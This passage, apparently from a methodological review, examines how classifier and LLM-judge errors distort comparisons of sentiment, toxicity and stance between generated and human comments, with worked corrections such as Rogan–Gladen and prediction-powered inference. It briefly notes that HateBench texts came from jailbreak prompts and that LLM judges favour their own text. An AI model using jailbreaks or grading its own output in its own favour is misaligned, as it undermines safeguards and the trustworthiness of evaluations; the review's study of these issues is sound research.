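Measuring the error rates only on human comments and applying them to both collections would take less labeling, but in the example it would widen the false gap from 8 points to 13, because the generated share becomes (0.42 − 0.10) / 0.60, or 53%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. Of two small models answering biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. An LLM judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind.

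### Text unlike the training data

Classifiers trained on human posts can do better on text written by language models than on human posts. In *HateBench* (2025), Shen and colleagues ran eight hate-speech detectors on text from six language models and on human posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. They compared macro-F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, balance missed cases against false alarms and count each class equally. All eight detectors scored higher on GPT-3.5's text than on the human posts. Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored 0.878 on GPT-3.5's text and 0.679 on the human posts.

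Among the texts that people judged not hateful, Perspective wrongly flagged 54% of GPT-4's and 19% of GPT-3.5's. Profanity appeared in 53% of these GPT-4 texts and 17% of the GPT-3.5 ones. At these error rates, Perspective would have flagged GPT-4's texts more often by 35 percentage points even if neither model had written anything hateful. Many of the texts came from jailbreak prompts, which get a model to write what it would normally refuse, so ordinary generated comments probably cause fewer false alarms. But error rates can differ widely even between two models from the same company, so a researcher can't measure them once and apply them to all generated text.

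A cut-off that is best on average can also be very inaccurate for one subject. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study with cut-offs that maximised each detector's overall F1. With these, Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people as hateful, but 508 of them weren't. One began "Gay people are awesome". The original study's results don't have this problem, so Becker and colleagues attribute it to their own cut-offs.

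### Sarcasm, dialect and length

All four tools in Gandy's opioid study mistook sarcasm for praise, especially when commenters pretended to sympathise with drug users. If people write more sarcasm than models do, these errors make the human comments look more positive than they are, and a study will underestimate how much more positive the generated comments are.

Asking a language model to look for sarcasm may help it catch more, but may also make it misread sincere remarks as sarcastic. In *Sarc7* (2025), Claude 3.5 sorted remarks into seven types of sarcasm or none. Adding information about emotion to the prompt raised its accuracy on deadpan sarcasm from 33% to 50%, close to the human 55%, but its accuracy on sincere remarks fell from 91% to 66%. Claude 3.5 is an old model, and naming a type of sarcasm is harder than noticing it, but the trade-off matters for any model used as a judge.

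Dialect can bias a comparison in the opposite direction. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers on Perspective and found evidence that it flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. If generated comments stick to standard English, they will seem more polite than human comments partly because Perspective wrongly flags some of the human ones. Perspective also gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 but gave the same insult in English 0.97, so a model that imitates a bilingual forum in English could look more toxic than the forum's users simply because it swears in English.

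Short comments contain little text for a classifier to judge. VADER separated positive from negative comments better when Gandy left out those under 100 characters. Classifiers can also misjudge long comments. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation, so it would have missed an insult at the end of a long human rant. Matching comments by length, as careful studies do, prevents much of this error, but it doesn't help if people put their insults at the end and models don't write any.

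### What "neutral" hides

Classifiers use the neutral class for comments with no feeling, comments with mixed feelings, and comments they can't interpret. In Gandy's study, people had labelled every comment in the comparison positive or negative, yet VADER gave 15% of them a score near zero. VADER's negative share rises 15 points, from 56% to 71%, in the study's binary table, apparently because that table counts the near-zero scores as negative.

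Gandy also dropped the 37% of comments that the human coder found neutral or unclear. The published error rates therefore don't cover such comments, which a study of a real forum has to include.

People misuse the neutral label as well. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) describes a post that accused someone of supporting paedophiles and told them to get a life. A coder had labelled it a personal attack, but the researchers dropped that label because it was rare, which left the post labelled "Neutral". If people write more such attacks than models do, a scheme like this hides the difference.

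Quotation causes a related error. *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) warns that VADER scores the words of a quoted claim but cannot tell whether the writer agrees with it. A comment that quotes an insult to object to it can get as negative a score as the insult itself.

### How far instruments disagree

Hutto and Gilbert reported an F1 of 0.96 for VADER on tweets, better than individual human raters. On Gandy's YouTube comments, its F1 was 0.38. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Gandy's is for the positive class alone, which made up only 12% of the comments. Gandy's human coder also read the whole discussion and judged each commenter's attitude to the video or to another comment, which is close to stance. Some of VADER's "errors" therefore arise because it measures sentiment instead.

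Gandy's published counts are enough to calculate the error rates of all four tools on negative comments. The last column of the table shows how large a real 20-point skew would appear if a tool had the same error rates on both collections.

| Tool | Reported as negative (people: 88%) | TPR | FPR | Apparent size of a 20-point skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 71% | 76% | 35% | 8 points |
| TEXT2DATA | 67% | 72% | 28% | 9 points |
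| LIWC tone | 82% | 85% | 56% | 6 points |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 98% | 99% | 92% | 1 point |

ChatGPT had the highest accuracy, at 88%, but labelling every comment negative would have been equally accurate, and ChatGPT would be nearly useless for detecting a skew. A tool can also be good at estimating the mood of one collection but poor at comparing two. LIWC, another word-list tool, came closest to the share of comments that humans labelled negative, and Gandy recommends it for estimating how common negative comments are. But it came that close partly because its misses and false alarms cancelled out, and it would show less than a third of a real difference between two collections.

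Tools with equal accuracy can also disagree. TweetHate, a RoBERTa model trained on tweets, labelled 86.6% of the original HateBench texts correctly, and GPT-5 mini labelled the same share correctly when Becker and colleagues tested it. But TweetHate tended to miss hate speech, while GPT-5 mini tended to label texts hateful when people didn't. Their published precision and recall imply that TweetHate would label about 42% of the texts hateful and GPT-5 mini about 52%, compared with 46% for people.

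*When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) tests VADER and a RoBERTa model on generated wording. A language model paraphrases 5,000 Yelp reviews already labelled positive or negative, with instructions to preserve the sentiment. This design is useful because it avoids labelling new text by hand, but the old labels are right only if the paraphrases keep the sentiment, which researchers studying sentiment drift can't assume.

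### Language models as judges

An LLM judge's error rate can depend heavily on which model wrote the text. Becker and colleagues hand-labelled 100 texts from each of nine models and compared their labels with GPT-5 mini's. The two sets of labels differed on 36% of the texts by OPT, a small older model, and on none of those by GPT-5 nano or GPT-OSS, which, like the judge, are from OpenAI. GPT-5 mini may be better at labelling text from related models, but these two also refused most of the prompts and wrote no hate speech, so their texts were easy to label.

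The ranking of hate-speech detectors may also depend on who or what labels the texts. TweetHate came first when people supplied the correct labels, but OpenAI's moderation tool came first on every measure when GPT-5 mini labelled a new set of texts. Becker and colleagues think this is probably because the labelling and the detection both used OpenAI models, although the texts had also changed.

Measurement is more circular when a model grades its own writing, as in a Reddit study in which GPT-4 judged GPT-4's comments. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the toxicity of four models using scores from Claude Haiku, one of the four. It found clear differences between Haiku and the other three, but the toxicity result rests on scores that Haiku gave its own answers. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) reviews research that found LLM judges favour text they generated themselves. In sentiment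 studies, a model that writes in a cheerful tone by default may also label that tone neutral, which would make the skew seem smaller than it is. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk, but only human labels can show whether any remains.

An evaluation can be circular even when the judge isn't a language model. Google, DeepMind and others used Perspective or similar tools to filter toxic text out of training data, and researchers then used Perspective to evaluate language models. As Hartmann and colleagues argue, such an evaluation can't reveal the filter's own mistakes. A model may have learned the kinds of abuse that Perspective misses, and Perspective will miss them again in the model's comments.

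An LLM judge's earlier verdicts can also influence its later ones in the same conversation. Temkit tested twelve models on yes-or-no judgements, each presented either alone or after a run of earlier verdicts. When the earlier verdicts were mostly negative or mostly positive, the next one shifted in the same direction by about 5 percentage points on average. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and verdicts shifted most on items the model was unsure about. The effect was weaker for moderating comments than for reviewing code, and may be close to zero for comments. Still, judging all the human comments in one conversation and all the generated ones in another could exaggerate the difference between them. Starting a new conversation for each comment avoids the problem.

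### Services that change or close

Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting new usage requests after February and won't help users migrate. Once Perspective closes, researchers won't be able to reproduce any skew measured with it or score new generated comments on the same scale.

Perspective's scores changed even while the service was running, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. A study that used old scores for its human comments and obtained new ones for its generated comments could have found a large fall in toxicity that was entirely due to the update.

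Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to check a replacement tool against Perspective, but not to score new comments. The best-known open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's data and shares many of its flaws. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its default model name points to the latest version, which may change. Becker and colleagues avoided this by requesting a dated version, but OpenAI could still withdraw it. The safest choice is a model that researchers can download and keep.

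### AI text in the reference corpus

If the reference corpus contains generated comments, correcting a measured skew for them requires their share, *c*. Because *c* is estimated with a classifier, it needs the same correction as any other reported share. The earlier estimate that models wrote about 18% of LinkedIn posts came from this correction, with an FPR of 6.56% and a TPR of 100%. If the detector catches only 80% of generated posts, the estimate rises to (23.16 − 6.56) / (80 − 6.56), or about 23%. With *c* at 23% instead of 18%, the earlier formula for a contaminated reference converts a measured skew of 20 points to a real skew of about 26 points instead of 24.

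Deleting every comment that a detector flags can create a new bias, because the detector would also remove human comments that are polished or polite. The remaining comments would then look rougher than what people really write. Reporting the skew with and without the flagged comments shows how much deleting them changes the result.

In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone using a large web crawl must presume it contains some generated text. Their method scores a whole corpus instead of single comments. It measures vocabulary, rare phrases and how much three small language models disagree about the text's predictability, then calculates how far the corpus is from a sample written before generative models spread. In small experiments, it correctly ranked test corpora by how much generated text they contained, but it doesn't estimate the share. It also needs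 a clean human sample from the same kind of source, and such samples are scarce.

Older kinds of automated posts also contaminate corpora. In the study of intellectual humility, 23 of the 359 hand-labelled posts contained the words "I am a bot", so a text search would have removed them.

### Combining machine and human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses hand labels to correct the average machine label directly. The researcher has the classifier label the whole collection and people label a random sample of it. The estimate is

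share in the collection (machine) + [share in the sample (people) − share in the sample (machine)].

In the opening example, if the samples reflect their collections exactly, this gives 34 + (40 − 34) = 40% for the human comments and 42 + (40 − 42) = 40% for the generated ones. The calculation doesn't require a TPR or an FPR, and it works whatever errors the classifier makes, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are right.

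A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the machine labels get. If *h* is the share that people label negative in the sample, and *q*<sub>all</sub> and *q*<sub>sample</sub> are the machine's shares in the collection and the sample, the estimate is

*h* + λ(*q*<sub>all</sub> − *q*<sub>sample</sub>).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the classifier. The best λ is higher for a better classifier, and in the example it is 0.64 for the human comments and 0.79 for the generated ones. Even with unlimited machine labels, a margin of ±8 points still takes about 142 hand labels per collection at the best λ, about half the 288 needed with hand labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs 315. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen.

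Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because PPI can be biased when the hand-labelled comments come from a different source. Rogan–Gladen handles this only if the classifier's error rates are the same in both sources. That assumption is doubtful for skews, so PPI with a fresh random sample from each collection is the better choice. PPI can still be wrong, though. In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its 95% interval excluded the true value.

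Design-based supervised learning, developed by Egami and colleagues, extends the idea to regressions and to samples in which some comments are more likely to be chosen than others. A researcher might hand-label half of the comments that look sarcastic but only a tenth of the rest. Each comment gets the value

machine label + (human label − machine label) / π

if a person labelled it, where π is its known chance of selection, and just the machine label otherwise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 human comments are in the sample, each with π = 0.1, and the classifier missed 12 negative ones and raised 6 false alarms. The corrections add up to (12 − 6) / 0.1 = 60 comments, which raises the reported 34% to 40%. The researcher can then use these values in a regression that controls for topic or length. Skipping the correction can bias the coefficients as well as the averages.

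The same logic applies to generated comments that stand in for people. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) uses real answers to correct a model's predictions, and concludes that uncorrected synthetic answers can't support claims about a population. A simulated forum likewise needs real comments to correct the generated ones.

All these methods treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree. Five annotators who sorted Temkit's forum comments into acceptable, borderline and unacceptable reached an agreement of only 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem. Annotators' errors mostly shrink the skew if they are the same for both collections, but if annotators misread the slang in human comments more often, more machine labelling won't correct the resulting error.

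### The minimum checks

A reader should expect a study of skew to provide the following:

- Hand labels for a random sample of each collection, from people who didn't know which comments were generated, along with a measure of how well they agreed.
- The classifier's TPR and FPR on each collection, with margins of error. A single accuracy figure, or an F1 from someone else's tweets, isn't enough.
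- The skew before and after correction, and preferably a second measurement with a different kind of tool.
- The exact version of each tool, the cut-offs, and the date of scoring. The same version should have scored both collections.
- For an LLM judge, the full prompt, a new conversation for each comment, and a different model family from the one that wrote them.
- The dates of the human comments, and for any written after November 2022, an estimate of how many a model wrote.

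Few studies provide all of this, but a reader can still calculate how large the classifier's errors would have to be to produce the result by themselves. In Tari and colleagues' study of election tweets, the classifier labelled 26.3% of the real tweets and 49.9% of the GPT-4o tweets positive. If the true shares were equal and the FPR was 10% on both sets, the classifier recognised at most 47% of the positive human tweets, and at that limit it would have had to recognise all of the positive generated ones. False positives could also explain the result. If 30% of the tweets in each set were truly positive and the classifier recognised 80% of those, it would have to mislabel 37% of the other GPT-4o tweets but only 3% of the other human ones. A hundred hand-labelled tweets from each set would probably reveal either difference.

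## Are generated comments more positive than human ones?

Generated comments are sometimes more positive than human ones, depending on the model's task. Posts that models write from examples usually sound more cheerful than people's, as Tari and colleagues' figures show. When models reply to posts about climate change or rephrase tweets, their text is mostly more neutral. When they improve student essays in English, the essays become slightly less positive. Models also tend to tone down abuse when they paraphrase it, which is a different kind of change.

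### Three patterns that look alike

Take an angrier version of the bike-lane comment:

> Another cyclist in hospital last night. I'm sick of this. Build the bike lane, you useless cowards.

A model that makes text more positive might write "It's wonderful how many people care about safe cycling!" One that makes text more neutral might write "A cyclist went to hospital last night. The council has not built the bike lane." A model that only removes hostility would drop "you useless cowards" and leave the rest as angry as before.

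Each pattern would lead to different labels. In this invented example, people wrote 100 comments, and the other rows show what a model might produce from them.

| | Negative | Hostile (included in negative) | Neutral | Positive | Net sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20 | −30 |
| Shift towards positive | 35 | 14 | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| Shift towards neutral | 25 | 10 | 65 | 10 | −15 |
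| Loss of hostility | 50 | 5 | 30 | 20 | −30 |

Net sentiment rises by 15 points in the neutral row, although the number of positive comments halves. The human comments were mostly negative, so a shift toward neutral raised more scores than it lowered. Researchers who report only an average could easily mistake this shift for cheerfulness. The share of positive comments is a better test because it rises when comments become more cheerful and falls when they become more neutral.

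The number of hostile comments falls in all three cases, so a fall in toxicity doesn't show which pattern produced it. The hostile share of the negative comments distinguishes a loss of hostility from the other two patterns. It is 40% in the first three rows and 10% in the last.

### Continuing and answering climate posts

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, had four models write both continuations of and responses to the same posts about climate change. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all released in 2024. The researchers sampled 200 tweets and 100 Reddit comments per month from much larger collections, or 12,200 tweets and 10,900 comments in total.

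In the continuation task, the researchers instructed the model to assume it was the post's author and expand the passage. In the reply task, they sent the post to the model as a chat message with no instructions. Without an instruction to write like another Twitter user, the model probably answered as a chat assistant would. The researchers then scored the posts and the generated text using an emotion classifier with seven labels.

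Fan and Xu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Discourse*, studied only replies, using the same posts and four models plus GPT-4o. The table combines both papers' figures for Gemma on Reddit. The middle column gives the share of posts whose emotion Gemma kept when continuing them, and the last column the share that got a neutral reply.

| Emotion of the post | Same emotion in the continuation | Neutral reply |
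|---|---|---|
| Anger | 34% | 52% |
| Fear | 38% | over 50% |
| Disgust | 22% | 58% |
| Sadness | 13% | 55% |
| Joy | 10% | 60% |
| Surprise | 1% | 68% |
| Neutral | 40% | 57% |

Gemma's continuations kept some of the original posts' emotion, especially anger and fear. Joy and surprise mostly disappeared, which is the opposite of what we would expect if sentiment had become more positive. Gemma also added emotion to three-fifths of the neutral posts, and many posts of every kind had angry continuations.

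Gemma's replies were mostly neutral, but their tone depended surprisingly little on the post. Angry posts got a neutral reply 52% of the time, and neutral posts only 57% of the time. Gemma seems to have used roughly the same tone for every post, usually neutral and occasionally angry. Even among the replies to disgusted posts, 21% were angry. If Gemma had been matching each post's tone and then softening it, nearly all the neutral posts should have got neutral replies.

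Among the other models, Llama 3 kept the original emotions more consistently, while Claude and Llama 3.3 were more neutral. On Twitter, however, Llama 3.3 continued a post's emotion better than Llama 3 did. Fan and Xu also noticed some positive emotion in Claude's replies that the other models' replies mostly lacked.

Classifier errors would produce some of this movement towards neutral even if the models preserved every post's emotion. Suppose that of 100 posts, 60 are neutral, 20 joyful and 20 angry, and the classifier labels 80% of each group correctly. It mislabels the remaining joyful and angry posts as neutral, and splits its errors on neutral posts equally between joy and anger. It would label 22 posts joyful, but 6 of those would actually be neutral. If a model then wrote one new text for each post with the same emotion, and the classifier made fresh errors at the same rates, it would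 label 8 of the 22 corresponding texts (36%) neutral.

In that example, the total number of neutral labels would stay at 56 because the errors move posts in both directions. A real shift towards neutral should raise the total. Xu and colleagues describe neutral text as more common overall in the generated collections, so such classifier errors probably aren't the whole explanation. But neither paper reports hand labels for emotion, and the classifier may well make different errors on chat-assistant prose than on tweets.

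### How strong the emotions were

Besides counting labels, Xu and colleagues compared the average score for each emotion in the human posts and in the generated text. Each cell below shows how many of the four models produced text that scored significantly higher or lower than the human posts.

| Emotion | Reddit, continuations | Reddit, replies | Twitter, continuations | Twitter, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
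| Anger | 4 lower | 4 lower | 2 lower | 2 lower |
| Disgust | 3 higher | 4 higher | 4 lower | 4 lower |
| Fear | 2 lower | No difference | 2 higher, 1 lower | 4 lower |
| Sadness | 1 higher | 1 higher | 2 lower | No difference |
| Joy | 2 lower | 2 lower | 2 lower | 1 lower |
| Surprise | 2 lower | 1 lower | 1 higher | 1 higher |
| Neutral | 2 higher, 1 lower | 4 lower | 3 higher | 4 higher |

At least one platform's emotion labels in the published table must be wrong, because the seven Twitter rows are identical to the seven Reddit rows except for the emotion names, down to the significance level of every comparison. The anger row for Reddit, for example, has the same values as the disgust row for Twitter. The Twitter labels fit the rest of the paper better, since Xu and colleagues describe the generated text as more neutral and less fearful and disgusted than the posts.

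Whichever set of labels is correct, no model scored significantly higher than the human posts on either anger or joy, and several scored lower on both. We would expect this result from a shift towards neutral.

The paper also reports that the share of text labelled angry rose in every case, although anger scores were lower. This could happen if fewer texts were strongly angry but more were mildly angry. Suppose 10 of 100 human posts score 0.95 for anger and the rest score 0.01, for an average of 0.104. If 15 of 100 generated texts score 0.55 and the rest score 0.01, the average falls to 0.091 even though more texts are angry.

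In Fan and Xu's tables, anger was weaker in all five models' replies than in human replies on both platforms, and the text matches. But the text contradicts the tables on fear and disgust. The tables also show lower neutral scores for every model than for people, which is hard to reconcile with replies that are mostly neutral. The two papers share posts, most of their models and two authors, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

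A larger problem is that both papers compare a reply with the post it answers, and people's replies may also be calmer than the posts that prompt them. The continuation task has a related weakness, because tweets have a strict length limit and the prompt set none for the text that followed. A long explanation of climate policy can easily be more neutral than a one-line complaint. Pagan and colleagues compared models' replies with those of real users and found that emotional tone helped distinguish the two, so the difference probably doesn't come entirely from the choice of comparison text.

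### Replies that scored as positive

Another study with almost the same design came to a different conclusion. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) uses VADER and LIWC to compare tweets with language models' replies to them. More positive tweets got more positive replies, so the models partly followed the tone of the tweets, but the replies were more positive overall. Every model's replies contained a higher proportion of positive emotion words than the tweets did, and every model that used negative emotion words used proportionally fewer of them.

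The choice of tool could explain much of the disagreement. VADER gives "That's a good point about sea levels" a positive score because of the word "good". The emotion classifier's only positive labels are joy and surprise, and the sentence expresses neither, so a correct label would be neutral. If a chat assistant begins every answer with a courteous phrase, VADER can therefore rate its comments as positive while the emotion classifier rates them as neutral. The models also differ, with those in the 2023 study at least a year older than the ones Xu and colleagues tested.

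Pyreddy and Zaman (2025) report the starkest difference, in *EmoXpt*. They collected 512 tweets about generative AI in March and April 2023, had ChatGPT answer them, and compared its answers with 429 human comments. They report that 90% of ChatGPT's answers were positive, compared with 27% of the human comments.

The study's design can't support so large a gap. Pyreddy and Zaman turned each text into an embedding and used k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items, to divide the texts into two clusters, instead of using a trained sentiment classifier. K-means doesn't use sentiment labels, so its clusters could reflect topic or style instead. They also ran it separately on the human and the generated texts, so "positive" may not mean the same thing in both. The human comments didn't form clear clusters. Their silhouette score, which measures how well clusters separate and has a maximum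 of 1, was 0.19, compared with 0.58 for ChatGPT's answers.

With two clusters, there is also no neutral class. If 20% of ChatGPT's answers were positive, 70% neutral and 10% negative, and the neutral ones ended up in the "positive" cluster, the result would be exactly 90% positive. The paper includes answers that are not especially positive, such as one denying that ChatGPT is "the cornerstone of Skynet" and another explaining that it has no access to details of its training data.

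The human and ChatGPT comments also don't cover the same tweets. About three-quarters of the tweets had no human comments, but ChatGPT answered many of them. And because the tweets were about generative AI, ChatGPT was often answering questions or accusations about itself. Even if it politely defends its maker's product, its comments might be much less positive on another topic, such as a tax rise.

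### Rewritten tweets

The clearest evidence for a shift towards neutral comes from a study of rewritten tweets. Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal had GPT-4 rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change and compared the VADER scores before and after. Positive and negative tweets both moved towards neutral. The negative ones moved further, so average sentiment rose, as Eshghi explains in Turner's *How Gen AI Changes the Sentiment of What we Write*. Press reports described the working paper in 2023, and *PNAS Nexus* published the study in February 2025, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*.

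The tweets therefore fit two of the descriptions at once. A simple model shows how. Let *s* be a draft's sentiment score and *s*′ the score of its rewrite, and suppose that

*s*′ = *a* + *b* × *s*.

Here *b* is the share of the original sentiment that the model keeps, and *a* is the amount it adds to every text. If the model only shifts texts towards neutral, *a* is 0 and *b* is below 1. If it only makes them more positive, *b* is 1 and *a* is above 0. With invented values of *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.6, a draft at −0.6 rises to −0.26 and a draft at +0.6 falls to +0.46. Both move towards neutral, but the negative draft moves more than twice as far.

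The same tool can then raise the average score on one platform and lower it on another. The average shifts by *a* − (1 − *b*) × (average draft score). With these values, a collection averaging −0.2 rises by 0.18, while one averaging +0.5 falls by 0.10. The shift is zero when the drafts average *a* / (1 − *b*), or +0.25. If the LinkedIn drafts averaged more than that, it would explain the slight fall that Wu and colleagues found there.

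Wang and colleagues also tried other models and prompts, including instructions to preserve the original sentiment. ScienceBlog reports that the emotions still weakened in every variation, and that Amazon reviews showed a similar effect. The team then used the rephrased tweets to repeat earlier research on public feeling about climate change, and the results differed noticeably from those based on the original tweets.

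VADER may exaggerate the effect, because capital letters and exclamation marks raise its scores. It scores "The new bike lane is GREAT!!!" at 0.77 and "The new bike lane is great." at 0.62. A model that removes the capitals and exclamation marks therefore makes the comment more neutral by this measure without changing a word. Readers might well find the edited version less enthusiastic too, even though the author's opinion of the bike lane is the same.

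Another test with Amazon reviews seems to contradict the finding. In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?* (2024), GPT-4 paraphrased reviews, and a classifier then identified their sentiment slightly more accurately than in the originals. The researchers suggest that paraphrasing may amplify the original signal. But accuracy measures how well a classifier can tell praise from complaint, not how strong the sentiment is. The paraphrases could therefore be more neutral and still easier to classify. For example, "Total JUNK!!! Thanks a lot" might become "I was disappointed with this product", which is milder but clearer.

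### Missing hostility

*What's Taboo for You?* (2025) provides more direct evidence about abuse, because human experts rather than a classifier labelled the sentences before and after paraphrasing. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, paraphrased sentences containing taboo or derogatory language. The experts judged that 51.6% of the taboo sentences had become merely informal, and that 58.9% of the derogatory ones had become informal, formal or polite. A faithful paraphrase would have been as offensive as the original.

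This supports a loss of hostility but doesn't rule out a broader change, because the experts labeled offensiveness, not sentiment. A derogatory sentence can become polite and still be just as negative about its target. To tell the difference, the test would have needed sentiment labels as well, and sentences that were angry but not abusive.

The climate studies can't fill this gap either, because they measured anger rather than hostility, and a cold, contemptuous insult might score low on anger. The lower anger scores could reflect fewer insults, calmer complaints, or both.

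### Rewritten arguments

Longer texts, by contrast, can become less positive when language models rewrite them. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had language models improve student essays and short arguments. All the models they analysed made the English texts less positive on average. They looked most closely at a 2024 version of Llama 3.1 70B, whose rewrites had an average polarity of 0.114 on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), down from 0.132 in the originals.

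Huber and Niklaus also calculated each text's shift as a percentage of its original polarity:

shift = (*s*′ − *s*) / |*s*| × 100%.

By this measure, 46% of the texts shifted down by more than 20%, 27% shifted up by more than 20%, and 26% shifted by 20% or less. The median shift was −14.6%, but the mean was +629%. Average polarity fell, so the high mean shift doesn't show that a few texts became extremely positive.

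The huge mean comes from dividing by numbers close to zero. If a text's polarity rises from 0.001 to 0.101, its shift is +10,000%, although a change of 0.1 is modest. If 99 texts shift by −15% and one shifts by +10,000%, the mean shift is about +85%, although all but one became less positive. The 20% cut-off has the same problem on a smaller scale. For a text with a typical polarity of 0.13, a 20% shift is a change of only 0.026, which few readers would notice.

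The German arguments became more positive, unlike the English ones. This may reflect a difference between the languages or between the sentiment tools, since Huber and Niklaus used a different tool for German, one that outputs probabilities for negative, neutral and positive. The average probability of positive was only 0.04 in the original German texts, so a rise to 0.08 would be a 100% increase. Testing the same arguments in both languages with a single multilingual classifier would make the comparison fairer.

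*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examines edits to essays from ArgRewrite, a collection that Huber and Niklaus also used, and counts emotional words with the NRC lexicon. Models increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, which fits none of the three descriptions. A shift towards neutral would have reduced both. The changes were larger when the models edited without feedback from human experts.

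Those percentages measure the density of emotional words (their share of all words), which can rise just because the rest of the text gets shorter. Huber and Niklaus found that models usually shortened essays. If a model cut a quarter of an essay's words, and none of them were emotional, the density of both positive and negative words would rise by a third. The edited essays may therefore contain no more emotional words than the originals. They would still read as more emotional per sentence, and the density of positive words rose more than that of negative ones.

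### Why the results differ

Grouping the studies by the task they gave the models resolves much of their disagreement. The table also gives the models' ages, because almost all of these models have since been replaced.

| Study | Models | Task | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tari and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024–25) | Write new posts from examples | Towards positive |
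| *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* | Models from 2023 or earlier | Answer tweets | Towards positive |
| Pyreddy and Zaman | ChatGPT (spring 2023) | Answer tweets about AI | Positive or neutral |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | Continue or answer climate posts | Towards neutral |
| Fan and Xu | The same four and GPT-4o (2024) | Answer climate posts | Towards neutral |
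| Wang and colleagues, as reported by ScienceBlog | GPT-4 (2023) and others | Rephrase climate tweets | Towards neutral, slightly positive |
| *What's Taboo for You?* | GPT-4o mini (2024) | Paraphrase offensive sentences | Loss of hostility |
| Huber and Niklaus | Llama 3.1 70B and smaller models (2024 or earlier) | Improve arguments | Towards neutral in English, positive in German |
| *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* | Several, including a Claude Haiku model (paper from 2026) | Edit essays | More emotional in both directions |

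New posts written by models tend to be more positive than human ones, while rewrites of human texts tend to be more neutral. This may be because a rewrite has to keep most of the original content, and it is easier to make a complaint milder than to make it cheerful without changing what it says. A model writing a new post can choose what to mention, so it can replace the complaint with good news. However, no study in the table gave the same models both tasks.

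Whether a model makes comments more positive depends partly on the sentiment of the human ones, which varies by platform and topic. Climate posts are often angry or fearful, so a model that pulls text towards neutral would make them calmer and raise their average sentiment. The student essays were already mildly positive, so the same tendency would lower their average. Real Instagram posts were already very positive, but all three of Tari and colleagues' models made their imitations even more positive, which a general pull towards neutral can't explain.

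Models given the same task also differ. Gemma turned many climate posts angry, while Llama 3 kept more of the original emotion. Llama 3.3 replied more neutrally than Llama 3, although both come from Meta and have 70 billion parameters. A finding about one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

Most of these models are about two years old or older. The newest evidence, from March 2026, is about essay editing, and it fits the familiar picture of bland, cheerful AI writing least well. Testing that picture on current models would require comparing their comments with human replies to the same posts. If the comments were compared only with the posts, any difference could come from the model or from the ordinary difference between posting and replying.

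## Do generated comments take different sides from the people they imitate?

Generated comments often take different sides from the people they imitate. A model writing as a forum member may agree with the forum when the real member wouldn't. When it edits a post, it may push the text towards one side of an issue regardless of the author's view. It may also argue strongly when it is supposed to express only mild support.

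### Opponents who stop objecting

Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, had GPT-4 replace real comments in two Reddit forums from the 2016 US presidential election, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for supporters of Hillary Clinton. They chose 387 users of Trump's forum and 100 of Clinton's who had posted in both 2015 and 2016. For each of these users' 10,708 comments from 2016, GPT-4 received the thread up to that point and wrote the next comment. Four versions of the prompt gave it different information about the user:

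- no history at all
- the user's real comments from 2015 and the posts they answered
- an invented comment that strongly supported the forum's candidate
- an invented comment that strongly opposed the candidate.

GPT-4 then labelled each comment as for the candidate, against or neutral.

When given no history, GPT-4 stayed largely neutral. It opposed the forum's candidate in 1.8% of its comments in Trump's forum and 0.6% in Clinton's. When given real histories, it supported the candidate more often and almost never opposed them, although 22.3% of the histories in Trump's forum and 11.0% of those in Clinton's opposed the candidate. Invented supporters backed the candidate in more than half of their comments, while invented opponents criticised the candidate in fewer than 30% of theirs.

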